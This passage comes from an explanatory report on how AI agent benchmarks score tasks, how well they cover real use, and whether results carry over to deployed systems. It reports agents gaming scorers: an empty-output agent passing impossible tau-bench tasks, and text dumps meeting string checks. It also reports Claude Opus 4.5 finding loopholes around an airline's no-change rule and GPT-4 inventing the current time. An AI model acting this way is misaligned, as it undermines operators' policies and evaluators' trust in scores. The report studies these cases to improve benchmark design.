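Here N is the number of tasks, and rᵢ is 1 if the agent passes task i and 0 if it fails. If the agent attempts each task several times, rᵢ is the share of attempts that pass, and the result is Pass@1.

Benchmarks that match tool calls often add the F1 score that HomeBench uses for partial credit. If the agent sends s calls, the reference solution has q calls, and m of them match, then precision is m / s, recall is m / q, and the formula reduces to

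F1 = 2m / (s + q)

The agent that first set the lamp to 30% sent three commands, two of which matched the two required. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.8, although it did the job. The agent that sent the commands in the wrong order left the lamp at 70% but has a perfect F1 score. Partial credit therefore penalizes good agents less but still misses this failure. F1 also counts every call equally, so forgetting to lock the front door lowers the score as much as forgetting to turn off a lamp. The score also depends on how the agent writes its calls, as HomeBench's errors over quotation marks showed.

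### An agent that does nothing

While auditing benchmarks for the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues scored an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%). An agent running on GPT-4o had scored about 35%.

The builders made these 19 tasks impossible on purpose. For example, a customer might want to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's policy. A good agent should look up the booking, apply the policy and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. If the task also doesn't require the agent to give the customer any information, an agent that does nothing passes both of τ-bench's checks.

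GPT-4o's score of 35% is hard to interpret because an agent could reach it by handling a third of the requests well or by refusing almost everything. A silent agent could score up to 38%, but GPT-4o wasn't necessarily less useful, since it could also pass tasks that require a change. The distortion is much smaller among the retail tasks, because only 6% of them are impossible.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent can pass some tasks by outputting excess text. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the required answer is text from the database, and the scorer only checks whether this text appears in the agent's messages. An agent that changed nothing and output the entire database would pass 40% of the airline tasks.

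A benchmark can prevent agents from passing infeasible tasks by doing nothing if it requires them to report why the task can't be done. In SynthDCB, an agent that cannot carry out a request has to submit a report with a code such as "device not found". Qwen3.5-2B, a small model whose responses were mostly too badly formatted to run, scored 0.0% on the 170 wholly infeasible tasks.

But the same model passed 42 of SynthDCB's 225 timing tasks (18.7%) while scoring 0.0% on the other four task families. MiniCPM5-1B, from a different company, had the same scores. Those 42 passes account for each model's entire overall score of 1.6%. Most likely, some targets are met without any action by the model as the simulated clock runs. The effect on stronger models' overall scores is small, but running an agent that does nothing takes so little effort that every benchmark builder could do it and publish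 the result.

### Solutions the builder did not foresee

Comparing final states can also fail an agent for finding a solution that the builder never considered. In the best-known case, from τ²-Bench, the airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy bookings, so the stored answer is for the agent to refuse.

When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5, the model found two ways around the rule against changing basic economy flights. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one. The other was to upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy allows for every ticket, and then change the flights. The scorer counted these attempts as failures.

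Anthropic has described this in two ways. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, it calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", though it concedes that similar behaviour could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. In the model's system card, a longer technical document, it calls both routes loopholes and says they conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the first description because it was launching the model.

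Whether the agent succeeded depends on what the airline wanted, which the written policy doesn't make clear. If the rule is meant to make people who need flexibility pay more, the upgrade satisfies it, because the passenger pays for the higher cabin. If the airline wanted no changes at all, the agent failed. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes, so the original failures are better evidence of a problem with the wording than of the model's unwillingness to follow a policy.

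Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which deals with the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and scoring.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 was level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and more than ten points ahead on the corrected ones. The loopholes explain only part of this, since all three models' scores rose and Anthropic made other changes at the same time. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

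The Agentic Benchmark Checklist tells builders to accept every final state that a successful agent could produce. This is easy for a task that involves a lamp, but for an airline task the builder has to anticipate every way an agent could complete it and decide which ones the company would welcome. SimuHome's tasks based on user complaints avoid some of this difficulty because they require only a change in the right direction.

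### Required and forbidden steps

An agent can reach the correct final state by guessing, so SimuHome (Seo et al.) also gives its tasks a list of required queries. For example, before an agent controls a device in the utility room, it should call `get_room_devices(utility_room)` to confirm that the device is there. The agent passes only if it reaches the goal and has made all the required calls.

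This rule would catch the agent that guessed the lamp's name, though whether that agent should fail is less clear. Guessing is reckless in an unfamiliar home, but an assistant that has worked in the same home for a year could reasonably remember which lamp is in the bedroom. Because the rule names a specific function, it would also fail an agent that confirmed the device existed by reading its settings, even though that agent had not guessed.

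Required queries would be most useful for SimuHome's tasks with contradictory times, but the published examples of infeasible scheduling tasks list none. Adding `get_current_time` as a required query would catch an agent that objects without checking the clock.

ToolSandbox has a more elaborate system. Lu and colleagues define *milestones*, events that must happen, and *minefields*, events that must not. In one task the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The four milestones are:

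1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the function for sending messages with the right arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text.

The scorer compares each milestone with each turn of the conversation and gives the match a value between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment of turns to milestones that has the highest average while keeping the milestones in a permitted order. If M⁺ is this average and M⁻ is the corresponding value for the minefields, the score is

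score = M⁺ if M⁻ = 0, otherwise 0

An agent that turned on the service and found the contact but never sent the message would have two full matches out of four, or 0.5. In another task, the agent must work out a length of time but can't find out the current time. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the function that subtracts one time from another. This call was a minefield, so the score was zero.

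Milestones allow for mistakes and different orders, and the first and fourth check the state instead of the agent's calls. A minefield that forbids changing the heating would also catch the last agent in the lamp example. But someone has to foresee each of these events. An agent that already had the phone number from earlier in the conversation would lose credit for skipping the contact search, even if the message arrived. Two experts wrote and checked the milestones for all 1,032 ToolSandbox scenarios. For each scenario, one expert created it and the other tested it by playing the agent. That would be hard to do for a benchmark that generates tens of thousands of tasks automatically.

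### The right list and one answer too many

When a task asks a question, the scorer has to compare the model's answer with the expected one, and small differences in format can decide the result. In SynthDCB, Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly found that the noise level in a garden was 45 but failed because it submitted the value as text instead of a number.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 4.3% on listing tasks is the most extreme case. In one of these tasks, the agent must check the noise level in a car's trunk, then say which of the cabin, exterior and trunk have a different level. Astra found readings of 40 in the trunk, 30 in the cabin and 120 outside. It submitted 40, then the correct list of the cabin and exterior, but the expected answer was only the list.

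Astra failed in this way in 129 of its 138 attempts at listing tasks. Counting these as successes would raise its score to 97.8%, so the low score is not due to an inability to find the right devices or rooms.

The case for calling it a failure to follow instructions is stronger. SynthDCB's instructions call for one answer per question, in order, and in the noise example the user asks to be told only one thing. Other models did this much more often, with GPT-5.6 Terra scoring 85.5% on the same tasks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also treats breaking a stated format as a real failure. This is sensible if another program reads the answers, since a program expecting a list might break if it received the number 40.

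However, the instruction allows Astra's reading. "Check the current noise" could be a request to report it, and Astra planned to "answer both queries in order". Someone in the car who heard that the trunk was at 40 and that the cabin and exterior differed from it would have what they wanted. The scorer matches the submitted answers to the expected ones, identifies the correct list and marks the number as extra, but still fails the whole task.

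The fairest description is that Astra broke an output rule that the benchmark could have stated more clearly. A single pass or fail doesn't show which rule it broke. A builder could report separate scores for finding the right answer and for submitting it as required. SynthDCB already partly does this with its separate measure of answer accuracy, which divides the number of matches by the number expected or the number submitted, whichever is larger. Astra scores 1/2 on the noise task by this measure.

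Accepting the 129 attempts could also change the ranking. Astra's overall score would rise from 82.0% to about 83.7%, which would put it above GPT-5.6 Terra's 82.6% unless the change also helped Terra. The effect could be larger because the same behavior appears in tasks that combine several requests. In one of these, GPT-6.1 Sol answered all six questions correctly but failed because it added two intermediate readings to its answer.

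To check their own tasks and scoring for faults, Zhu and colleagues had language models classify all 27,252 failed first attempts by the 22 tested models. These classifiers attributed 212 of the failures (0.8%) to the benchmark. One of these tasks asked which of two spaces in a car was quieter, and the stored answer was an empty list. But the classifiers labeled all 43 of Astra's extra answers on first attempts at listing tasks as Astra's errors. The 0.8% therefore counts failures where the classifiers found an inconsistency, and leaves out those caused by rules that are consistent but open to dispute.

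### A model as the judge

Some answers have no fixed form. If a user asks for a humidifier that doesn't exist, the agent can explain the problem in many ways, so comparing its words with a stored sentence wouldn't work. Seo and colleagues use a language model to judge all of SimuHome's infeasible requests and its questions about the home, which make up 350 of the 600 tasks. The judge sees the request, the goal, the agent's steps and its final answer. It votes three times, and the majority decides.

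Seo and colleagues tested the judge against people on 70 attempts. The judge agreed with the people's consensus at κ = 0.826, while the people agreed with each other at κ = 0.913. If about half the attempts succeeded, the judge would have disagreed with the consensus on about six of the 70, and the people with each other on about three. So the judge was good but made more mistakes than a careful person would.

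They also read 155 attempts that the judge had marked as failures and found it was wrong about only five. This suggests that the judge rarely fails attempts unfairly, but the check can't detect attempts it wrongly passed, so a lenient judge would do very well on it. The first comparison could reveal leniency, but it covered only 70 attempts across seven kinds of task, or about ten of each.

The judge's instructions can also cause errors. When someone asks how humid the kitchen is, SimuHome's judge must fail an agent that answers "50%" without naming the room, though most people would be happy with that answer. The agent's own instructions tell it to include the room, so here too the score partly measures whether the agent obeys a rule that a user wouldn't care about.

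Judges can also mark empty replies as correct. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some tasks are impossible and have "N/A" as their stored answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply to these tasks. This error and a loose method of matching text inflated WebArena's scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

A builder can score much of an agent's handling of infeasible requests without a judge by giving the agent a fixed list of reasons to choose from, as SynthDCB does, and having a program check the choice. Zhu and colleagues also had a language model assess the written explanations, which hardly changed the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right reasons 93.9% of the time, and its reports passed the model's assessment 93.5% of the time. The disadvantage is that the agent can tell from the list, before it starts, that a request may be infeasible.

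### Succeeding once or every time

Pass@1 doesn't measure an agent's consistency. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks many times. The first always solves eight and never the other two. The second solves each task 80% of the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 80%, but the second could fail any task on any attempt.

To capture this difference, Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* with τ-bench. Like the pass^5 in Kirgis and colleagues' audit, it requires success in every attempt. If the k attempts are independent and pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, then

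pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_N^k) / N

With five attempts, the first agent still scores 80%. The second scores 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. (The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It would be 80% for the first agent and almost 100% for the second, which reverses their order.)

Builders don't know each pᵢ and have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

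C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four successes in five attempts and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 60%.

The agent that does nothing gets the same result on every trial, so its pass^k on τ-bench's original airline tasks is 38% for any k. That is well above the 20.8% that Kirgis and colleagues' models averaged for pass^5. A measure of reliability can therefore make a scoring fault look worse, because only agents whose results vary between trials score lower as k rises.

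Consistency has received less attention in device benchmarks. Most models tested on SynthDCB made three attempts at each task, but the top-scoring Gemini 3.8 Flash made only one, which isn't enough to calculate pass^k for any k above 1. Zhu and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. This makes repeated attempts more alike. Each attempt at a task uses the same wording and starting state, though people at home would vary both.

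Consistency matters more for some tasks than for others. A lamp command that works 95% of the time has a 21% chance of working every evening for 30 days, but the user can repeat the request when it fails. For a command that locks the front door at night, one unnoticed failure could be serious, so pass^k is the more relevant figure.

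## How much of real use the tasks cover

A benchmark can have sound tasks and fair scoring and still test things that people rarely ask for. Its coverage of lamps, for example, depends on whether the simulated lamp has the functions of real lamps, whether the tasks include the requests people make about lamps, and whether each request is about as common in the benchmark as in real use. SynthDCB's lamps can change colour temperature and some of its requests ask for this, but that doesn't show how often people want it.

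The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much real work it covers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto a US government database of occupations. WebShop, a shopping benchmark, covered 8.7% of the database's work domains with 12,251 tasks, while GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, covered 47.8% with 220 tasks.

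### One robot vacuum, three levels of documentation

Zhu and colleagues measured coverage of functions and requests for one device, a robot vacuum. They had GPT-5.6 Sol build it three times, once each from a description of about 60 characters, an overview of about 770, and the complete protocol, a technical document of about 90,000. They then inspected and ran each version to see how much of a checklist drawn from the protocol it covered.

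| Completely covered | Brief description | Overview | Full protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties (of 23) | 3 | 18 | 22 |
| Functions (of 29) | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Events and effects (of 39) | 6 | 30 | 30 |

With the full protocol, the simulation also partly covered the other ten functions. The gaps included missing triggers for schedules and some combinations of optional arguments that didn't work. Coverage also depends on how the simulation is built. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same model at its highest reasoning effort, fully covered all 23 properties and 22 functions, but only 19 of the events and effects.

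Zhu and colleagues measured coverage of requests by generating 1,000 tasks for each version of the vacuum and comparing them with 854 instructions from industrial test cases. They grouped these instructions into 172 *intents*, such as starting a clean or changing the suction, so that different wordings of the same request counted together. The tasks from the full-protocol version covered 81.6% of the instructions and 69.8% of the intents, while those from the brief description covered 15.2% of the instructions.

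Coverage of intents was lower because the generator tended to miss intents with few test instructions. The 52 or so intents with no match can't contain more than the roughly 157 unmatched instructions, so they average at most about three each, compared with almost six for the covered intents.

GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether tasks matched instructions, and its rules were generous. A generated task had to share an instruction's main action, so a request for more suction could not match one for less. But the judge ignored the room, exact amounts, dates and the number of repetitions, so a task to clean the kitchen twice could match a request to clean the bedroom once. A request for the vacuum to come "here" could also match, even if the simulation did not represent the user pointing at the floor. The rules were stricter for two kinds of instruction. A combined request could match only a task that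 included all its main actions, and an instruction that called for a clarifying question could not match an ordinary command.

The 81.6% figure therefore measures whether the tasks have the same broad purposes as the test instructions. An agent could pass all the matching tasks and still fail many of the original requests because of their wording or details.

The test cases also came from the same source as the protocol. Engineers write test cases to test a device's functions, so tasks generated from a description of those functions are likely to match the test cases. Owners' requests might match less well, since owners don't read the protocol and may ask for things the vacuum can't do. Both the protocol and the instructions are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the comparison.

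The result also doesn't apply directly to the rest of SynthDCB. Zhu and colleagues built this vacuum only for the experiment and left it out of the benchmark. They generated 1,000 tasks for it. The test set has 2,560 tasks for 114 classes of device, or about 22 per class, although many tasks involve several devices. The experiment is good evidence that detailed documentation improves coverage, but it doesn't show how well SynthDCB covers what people do with other devices such as ovens or door locks.

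### How the mix of requests changes the score

Each of the 854 instructions counts equally in this comparison, whether owners would use it every day or never. Frequency matters because a benchmark's overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_Ks_K

Here w is the share of tasks that belong to a type, s is the model's success rate on that type, and K is the number of types. If two models have different strengths, changing the shares can change which one scores higher.

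HomeBench is a convenient example because Li and colleagues published separate results for its five types of request. The table compares GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B, both with four worked examples in the prompt, for HomeBench's mix of requests and for an invented mix in which most requests are simple and feasible.

| Type of request | HomeBench's mix | Invented mix | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
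| One device, feasible | 35.6% | 90% | 74.25% | 82.27% |
| One device, infeasible | 39.0% | 5% | 87.10% | 35.77% |
| Several devices, all feasible | 1.4% | 5% | 45.71% | 51.02% |
| Several devices, all infeasible | 0.6% | 0% | 61.86% | 6.19% |
| Several devices, mixed | 23.4% | 0% | 23.35% | 2.95% |
| **Overall, HomeBench's mix** | | | 66.85% | 44.60% |
| **Overall, invented mix** | | | 73.5% | 78.4% |

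In HomeBench's mix, GPT-4o leads by 22 points. (The published shares and success rates give Qwen 44.69%, not 44.60%, but the difference is too small to matter here.) In the invented mix, Qwen's score is

0.90 × 82.27 + 0.05 × 35.77 + 0.05 × 51.02 ≈ 78.4

and it leads by about five points. Neither model got any better or worse at a single type of request.

The same figures show how common infeasible requests must be for GPT-4o to come out ahead. If every request involved one device and a share x were infeasible, the two models would tie when

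74.25(1 − x) + 87.10x = 82.27(1 − x) + 35.77x

which gives x ≈ 13.5%. A company choosing between these models would only need to know whether its users' infeasible requests were above or below that share. Both models are now old, so this is an illustration and not a recommendation.

The ranking of current models can also depend on the mix of settings in the tasks. On SynthDCB, GPT-5.6 Terra scores 82.6% and GPT-6 Astra 82.0%. Half of the tasks take place in homes, 30% in cars and 20% on phones. If each setting counted equally, Astra would lead by 84.4% to 83.9%, because it does much better than Terra on phones.

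The mix of tasks affects smaller models even more. Qwen3.5-27B scores 55.3% on SynthDCB overall but 88.8% on the 522 tasks that only require the agent to operate devices. Its overall score is low mainly because it succeeds on only 34.9% of the tasks that combine separate requests, which make up more than half of the test set. It might work quite well for a household that mostly gives simple commands, at least if its requests were as clear as SynthDCB's.

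### What people ask home assistants to do

Some usage data exists, but most of it is too old or too coarse to supply the weights. The most detailed comes from *Music, Search, and IoT* (Ammari et al., 2019), which analysed logs of about 259,000 commands from 82 Amazon Alexa users and 88 Google Home users, recorded from 2015 to 2017.

According to Mozilla's summary, device control made up about 17% of Alexa commands and 10% of Google Home commands, behind music and search. That is roughly 40,000 commands. Most turned lights on or off, while others changed their colour or controlled thermostats. By comparison, SynthDCB's simplest category of control task accounts for 171 of its 2,560 test tasks, or 6.7%.

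The logs also contain failures that benchmarks with written instructions miss. In 11% of Alexa entries and 17% of Google Home entries, the device failed to interpret the request or treated other conversation as a command. The two companies log errors differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. These entries differ from HomeBench's infeasible requests because the assistant has to detect that it misheard the request or that nobody was talking to it.

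What people use an assistant for also depends on who they are. *Differences in Interactions with a Conversational Agent*, a study of people using the Clova assistant, found that music accounted for almost half of older adults' interactions. Younger adults listened to significantly less music and checked the weather significantly more often. An average over all users could therefore misrepresent how people use a product aimed at one group.

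More recent figures come from companies and give little detail. In October 2026, Amazon Japan reported over 2.6 billion smart-home actions in the past year and nearly 30 billion Alexa interactions in the past three, according to a Japanese news report, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). If the interactions were spread evenly over the three years, that would be about one smart-home action for every four interactions. The share of requests that involve devices may be smaller, because one request can turn off several lights. Amazon's examples were simple, such as turning on the air conditioner.

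Logs also reflect what the assistant can do. One user in the Alexa and Google Home study was frustrated that he had to say "turn the kitchen light off" because "turn the light off" didn't work in his kitchen. Someone who learns this will use the longer command, and the log will make people's natural language look more precise than it is. People also stop asking for things that never work. A benchmark that copied the frequencies in an old log would therefore leave out some of the requests people would make of a better assistant.

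Alexa+, Amazon's newer generative-AI assistant, shows how the mix of requests can shift. *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that customers use it two to three times as often as the older Alexa and use smart-home devices over 50% more. If device use rose by 50% while total use doubled, the share of requests about devices would fall by a quarter, even though people made more of them. Early users of Alexa+ may also differ from other customers.

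None of these figures separates feasible device requests from infeasible ones or counts how many devices each request involves. They make a mix of mostly simple commands more plausible than HomeBench's mix, but the 90%, 5% and 5% in the example are still guesses. Companies that sell assistants could measure these shares from their logs and publish them without releasing anyone's commands.

### What people ask agents to do at work

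*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 published tools that use the Model Context Protocol and found that 67% were for software development and IT. Tools for finance and business management made up 18%, but the servers that provide them accounted for only 5% of downloads. A benchmark that sampled published tools at random would give finance and business much more weight than their share of downloads would. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, since people may download a tool and never run it, or run it thousands of times.

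*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examined records of Codex use and found that, besides programming, people used it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. The study treats OpenAI's own staff as a preview of future use because they have no limits on how much AI they can use. They also share a lot of knowledge about how to use it, so their mix of tasks may differ from that at other companies.

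Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used employment data as a substitute for usage data. The 43 benchmarks they examined covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills, with a domain counted as covered if even one task matched it. But most tasks were in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of tasks were in management and 0.3% in legal work, although a language model classed 88% and 70% of the work in these fields, respectively, as digital. The researchers suggest that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify and check.

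Employment is an imperfect guide to what an agent benchmark should contain, because people won't delegate all kinds of work equally. Somerstep and colleagues came closer to measuring demand by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They classified 47.2% of about 1.67 million English conversations as related to work, matched these to occupational tasks, and chose nine common occupations for their benchmark. But the conversations show what people asked a chatbot to write or explain, not what they would ask an agent to do with their accounts and files. The available tools also limited the benchmark, because the tool servers that Somerstep and colleagues found covered at most 33% of the types of software listed for these occupations.

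Even a benchmark that starts from real logs may not match how often different kinds of task occur in real use. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied user logs and identified three habits that earlier benchmarks often missed. People combine several simple requests, leave out information they gave earlier, and switch between tasks, questions and casual conversation. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 1,024 tasks in 256 conversations. By design, the tasks are split equally among those that need one tool, several tools, no tool, or a clarifying question. They also report that 100% of the benchmark has information hidden in the earlier conversation, which is probably more than in real use.

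This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it makes the headline result hard to interpret. None of the 57 models tested completed more than 15% of the conversations, and a conversation counts as a success only if all four of its tasks are right. The best model, an early Gemini reasoning model, got 61.0% of individual tasks right. If the tasks were independent, it would complete 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of the conversations, close to the 14.45% it achieved. It also did far better on tasks that needed no tool (94.9%) than on those that needed several (40.2%), so a different mix of tasks would give a different score. Newer models may do better on every type of task.

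### Comparing synthetic data with real data

A builder who has some real data can measure how closely synthetic tasks resemble it. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, May 2026) provides a set of measures for this, covering *validity* (whether the stored tool calls and answers accomplish the instruction), *fidelity* (how similar the synthetic data is to the real data) and *diversity* (how varied the synthetic data is).

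One measure of fidelity compares how often each tool appears in the two datasets. If p is a tool's share of calls in the real data and q is its share in the synthetic data, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Suppose 60% of a household's calls control lights, 30% control heating and 10% control locks, while a synthetic benchmark divides its calls equally among the three. The distance between the two is ½ × (0.267 + 0.033 + 0.233), or about 0.27, so the builder would have to move about 27% of the benchmark's calls to another category to match the household.

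Two other measures, precision and recall, compare the text of synthetic and real examples. Precision is the share of synthetic examples that closely resemble some real example, and recall is the share of real examples that closely resemble some synthetic one. Zhu and colleagues' 81.6% for the robot vacuum is a kind of recall. They did not report precision, so it's unclear how many of the 1,000 generated tasks resembled none of the test cases.

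Wang, Maddi and colleagues tested their measures by damaging data in known ways. When they hid a growing share of the words in real instructions and had a language model fill the gaps, precision fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while diversity rose. When they repeated one example many times, the synthetic instructions still looked realistic but covered less of the original data. A builder who checked only precision or only diversity would therefore miss one of these kinds of damage.

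One case study removed 90% of the examples for half of the attraction types in a travel dataset, then tried to restore the balance. Replacing words in the remaining instructions was quick but reduced validity from 1.0 to 0.82. For example, a user might ask for sporting attractions and the assistant would still offer museums or concerts. Generating new examples with GPT-4o-mini kept validity at 0.99 and raised diversity from 0.48 to 0.70, close to the original 0.72. Two smaller models also produced valid examples, but these were much less like the original data.

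The most direct test of benchmark rankings is whether agents keep the same order on real and synthetic tasks. The order stayed largely the same in the word-hiding test, even though the pattern of tool calls changed. But Wang, Maddi and colleagues compared only three agents, whose models have about one, four and eight billion parameters. Models that differ this much in size are more likely to keep their order than two close competitors such as Astra and Terra.

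The larger limitation is that the "real" data in these experiments came from three existing benchmarks, with 200 to 260 examples each, and not from logs of people using a product. The experiments show that SynAE can detect when one dataset differs from another, but not that any synthetic benchmark resembles real use. SynAE's fidelity measures also can't help a builder who has no real data to compare against.

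Matching the frequencies of real requests isn't always the best design. If only one request in a thousand concerns a door lock, a set of 1,000 tasks with matching frequencies would contain about one, which is too few to measure how often a dangerous failure occurs. A builder can oversample rare requests and weight the results to reflect real use, but should also report the success rate on those requests separately.

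### Why more tasks may add little information

Generating more tasks is cheap, but tasks from the same home are not independent. If a model confuses two similarly named lamps, it may fail every request about either of them. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and they correct for it with the *design effect*:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

n_eff = n / D

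Here n is the total number of tasks, m is the number per home, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same home. The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise average.

HomeBench has 17,366 test requests across 100 homes. If the requests are spread evenly, m is about 174. Li and colleagues don't report ρ, so the table shows what several assumed values would mean for GPT-4o's score of 66.85%.

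| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of requests | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 17,366 | ±0.7 points |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | about 6,400 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.05 | 9.6 | about 1,800 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.10 | 18.3 | about 950 | ±3.0 points |

Even a small correlation removes most of the apparent precision. Adding requests in the same homes hardly helps, because the effective number of requests cannot exceed the number of homes divided by ρ. For 100 homes and a ρ of 0.05, that limit is 2,000. Ten times as many requests in the same homes would raise the effective number only from about 1,800 to 1,980. Ten times as many homes, with the same number of requests in each, would raise it to about 18,000.

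SynthDCB is less affected because its tasks come from 130 worlds, with about 20 test tasks per world if they are evenly spread. At the same assumed correlation, its 2,560 tasks are equivalent to about 1,320 independent ones. The margin of error on Gemini 3.8 Flash's 88.8% score grows from about 1.2 points to 1.7. SMH-Bench's 220 complex tasks, which all take place in one home, would be equivalent to only about 18 independent tasks.

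Comparisons between two models can be more precise than these figures suggest, because both models are tested on the same homes. A confusing layout may lower both scores and leave the difference between them almost unchanged. If benchmark builders published results for each home, anyone could estimate ρ and work out how much the correlation matters.

The formula also treats the homes as independent draws from all those the generator could produce. Any peculiarity of HomeBench's room rules or of GPT-3.5's wording affects every home, so generating more homes wouldn't reveal it. A few hundred tasks based on real homes, or made by an unrelated generator, would better test whether a result depends on how HomeBench was built.

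## Whether scores carry over to deployed systems

To test directly whether scores carry over, researchers have to run the same agents in the simulation and in real use, then compare their success rates, rankings and types of failure.

### Level, ranking and kinds of failure

These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose three agents attempt the same requests in a simulated home, where every valid command takes effect, and in a real home, where a command gets lost in a quarter of tasks.

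| Agent | Simulated home | Real home, no agent checks | Real home, only C checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 52.5% | 70% |

If none of the three agents checks whether its commands worked, each loses a quarter of its successes. Their ranking stays the same, but A's failure rate rises from 10% to 32.5%. A developer could therefore rely on the simulation to choose between the agents, but a manufacturer could not rely on it to estimate how often a door will stay unlocked.

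Now suppose C always reads the device's state after a command and resends the command if nothing has changed. Its score stays at 70% in the real home, which moves it from last place to first. Checking and resending didn't raise its score in the simulation because no commands got lost there. Comparing the causes of failure would expose the problem even before the ranking did, since all of A's failures in the simulation are its own mistakes, while lost commands cause more than two-thirds of its failures in the real home.

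A real trial would also need about 900 independent tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 85%. Running that many is easy in a simulator but would take a long time in a house, because someone has to wait for appliances such as the dishwasher to finish.

### Current scores

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest score on SynthDCB, at 88.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scores 82.6%, GPT-6 Astra 82.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 81.7%. Zhu and colleagues warn that moving directly to physical systems could be dangerous, especially for locks, vehicles and heating. They call for independent safety checks, permission controls, human oversight and a way to undo actions before anyone deploys such an agent.

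They report results for homes, cars and phones separately, which allows a limited test of whether rankings carry over between settings. Across all 22 models, the rank correlation between homes and phones is 0.95, where 1 would mean the same order. The same eight models lead in both settings, but among those eight the correlation is only 0.21. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra comes second in homes and seventh on phones. All eight score between 91% and 98% on phones, so chance probably explains some of the difference in order.

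Larger gaps can reverse too. Claude Haiku 4.5 beats Qwen3.5-27B 63.5% to 53.8% on the home tasks but loses 33.7% to 65.0% on the phone tasks. Since rankings can reverse between two parts of one benchmark, a small lead in a simulated home is weak evidence of a lead in a real one.

The scores also depend on settings that a company could change. In a separate analysis of five leading models, Zhu and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's turns from 20 to 50. Gemini achieved 14.7 percentage points more of its environmental goals, such as a target room temperature, while each GPT model gained only 0.13 points. A company that allowed longer sessions might see a bigger gap between Gemini and its rivals than the one in the published scores.

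### Simulated and real devices

Apparently, no one has published a study comparing the same language-model agents' scores on simulated and physical home devices. Li and colleagues, who built HomeBench, argue that the two are equivalent because virtual and physical devices accept the same calls, so a model passes if it writes the correct ones. They also consider the lack of mechanical delays an advantage of virtual testing.

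This is reasonable for testing whether the model chose the right command. But a correct call to a real lamp can still fail, and the assistant then has to notice the failure. Li and colleagues also cite two earlier systems, Sasha and SAGE, as preliminary evidence that language models can work in smart-home assistants, but this evidence doesn't show how closely a simulated score would match the performance of such assistants.

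Customer-service benchmarks have come a little closer, since researchers have replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people, but the shop and its database remained simulated.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending is a rare case where the same company has built a simulation and run a real business. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, created Vending-Bench to see whether an agent could manage a simulated vending business over a long period. In 2025, it worked with Anthropic to put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The trial lasted one month, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025).

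Willison writes in *Project Vend* that the model had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. People still restocked the machines and helped with some orders, for a fee.

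A matched test of transfer would give the same model the same starting money and similar stock and customers in both settings, but none seems to exist. The month in one office was also a single run, so nobody can separate the model's skill from luck. The customers worked at AI companies and may have treated the shop differently than most people would.

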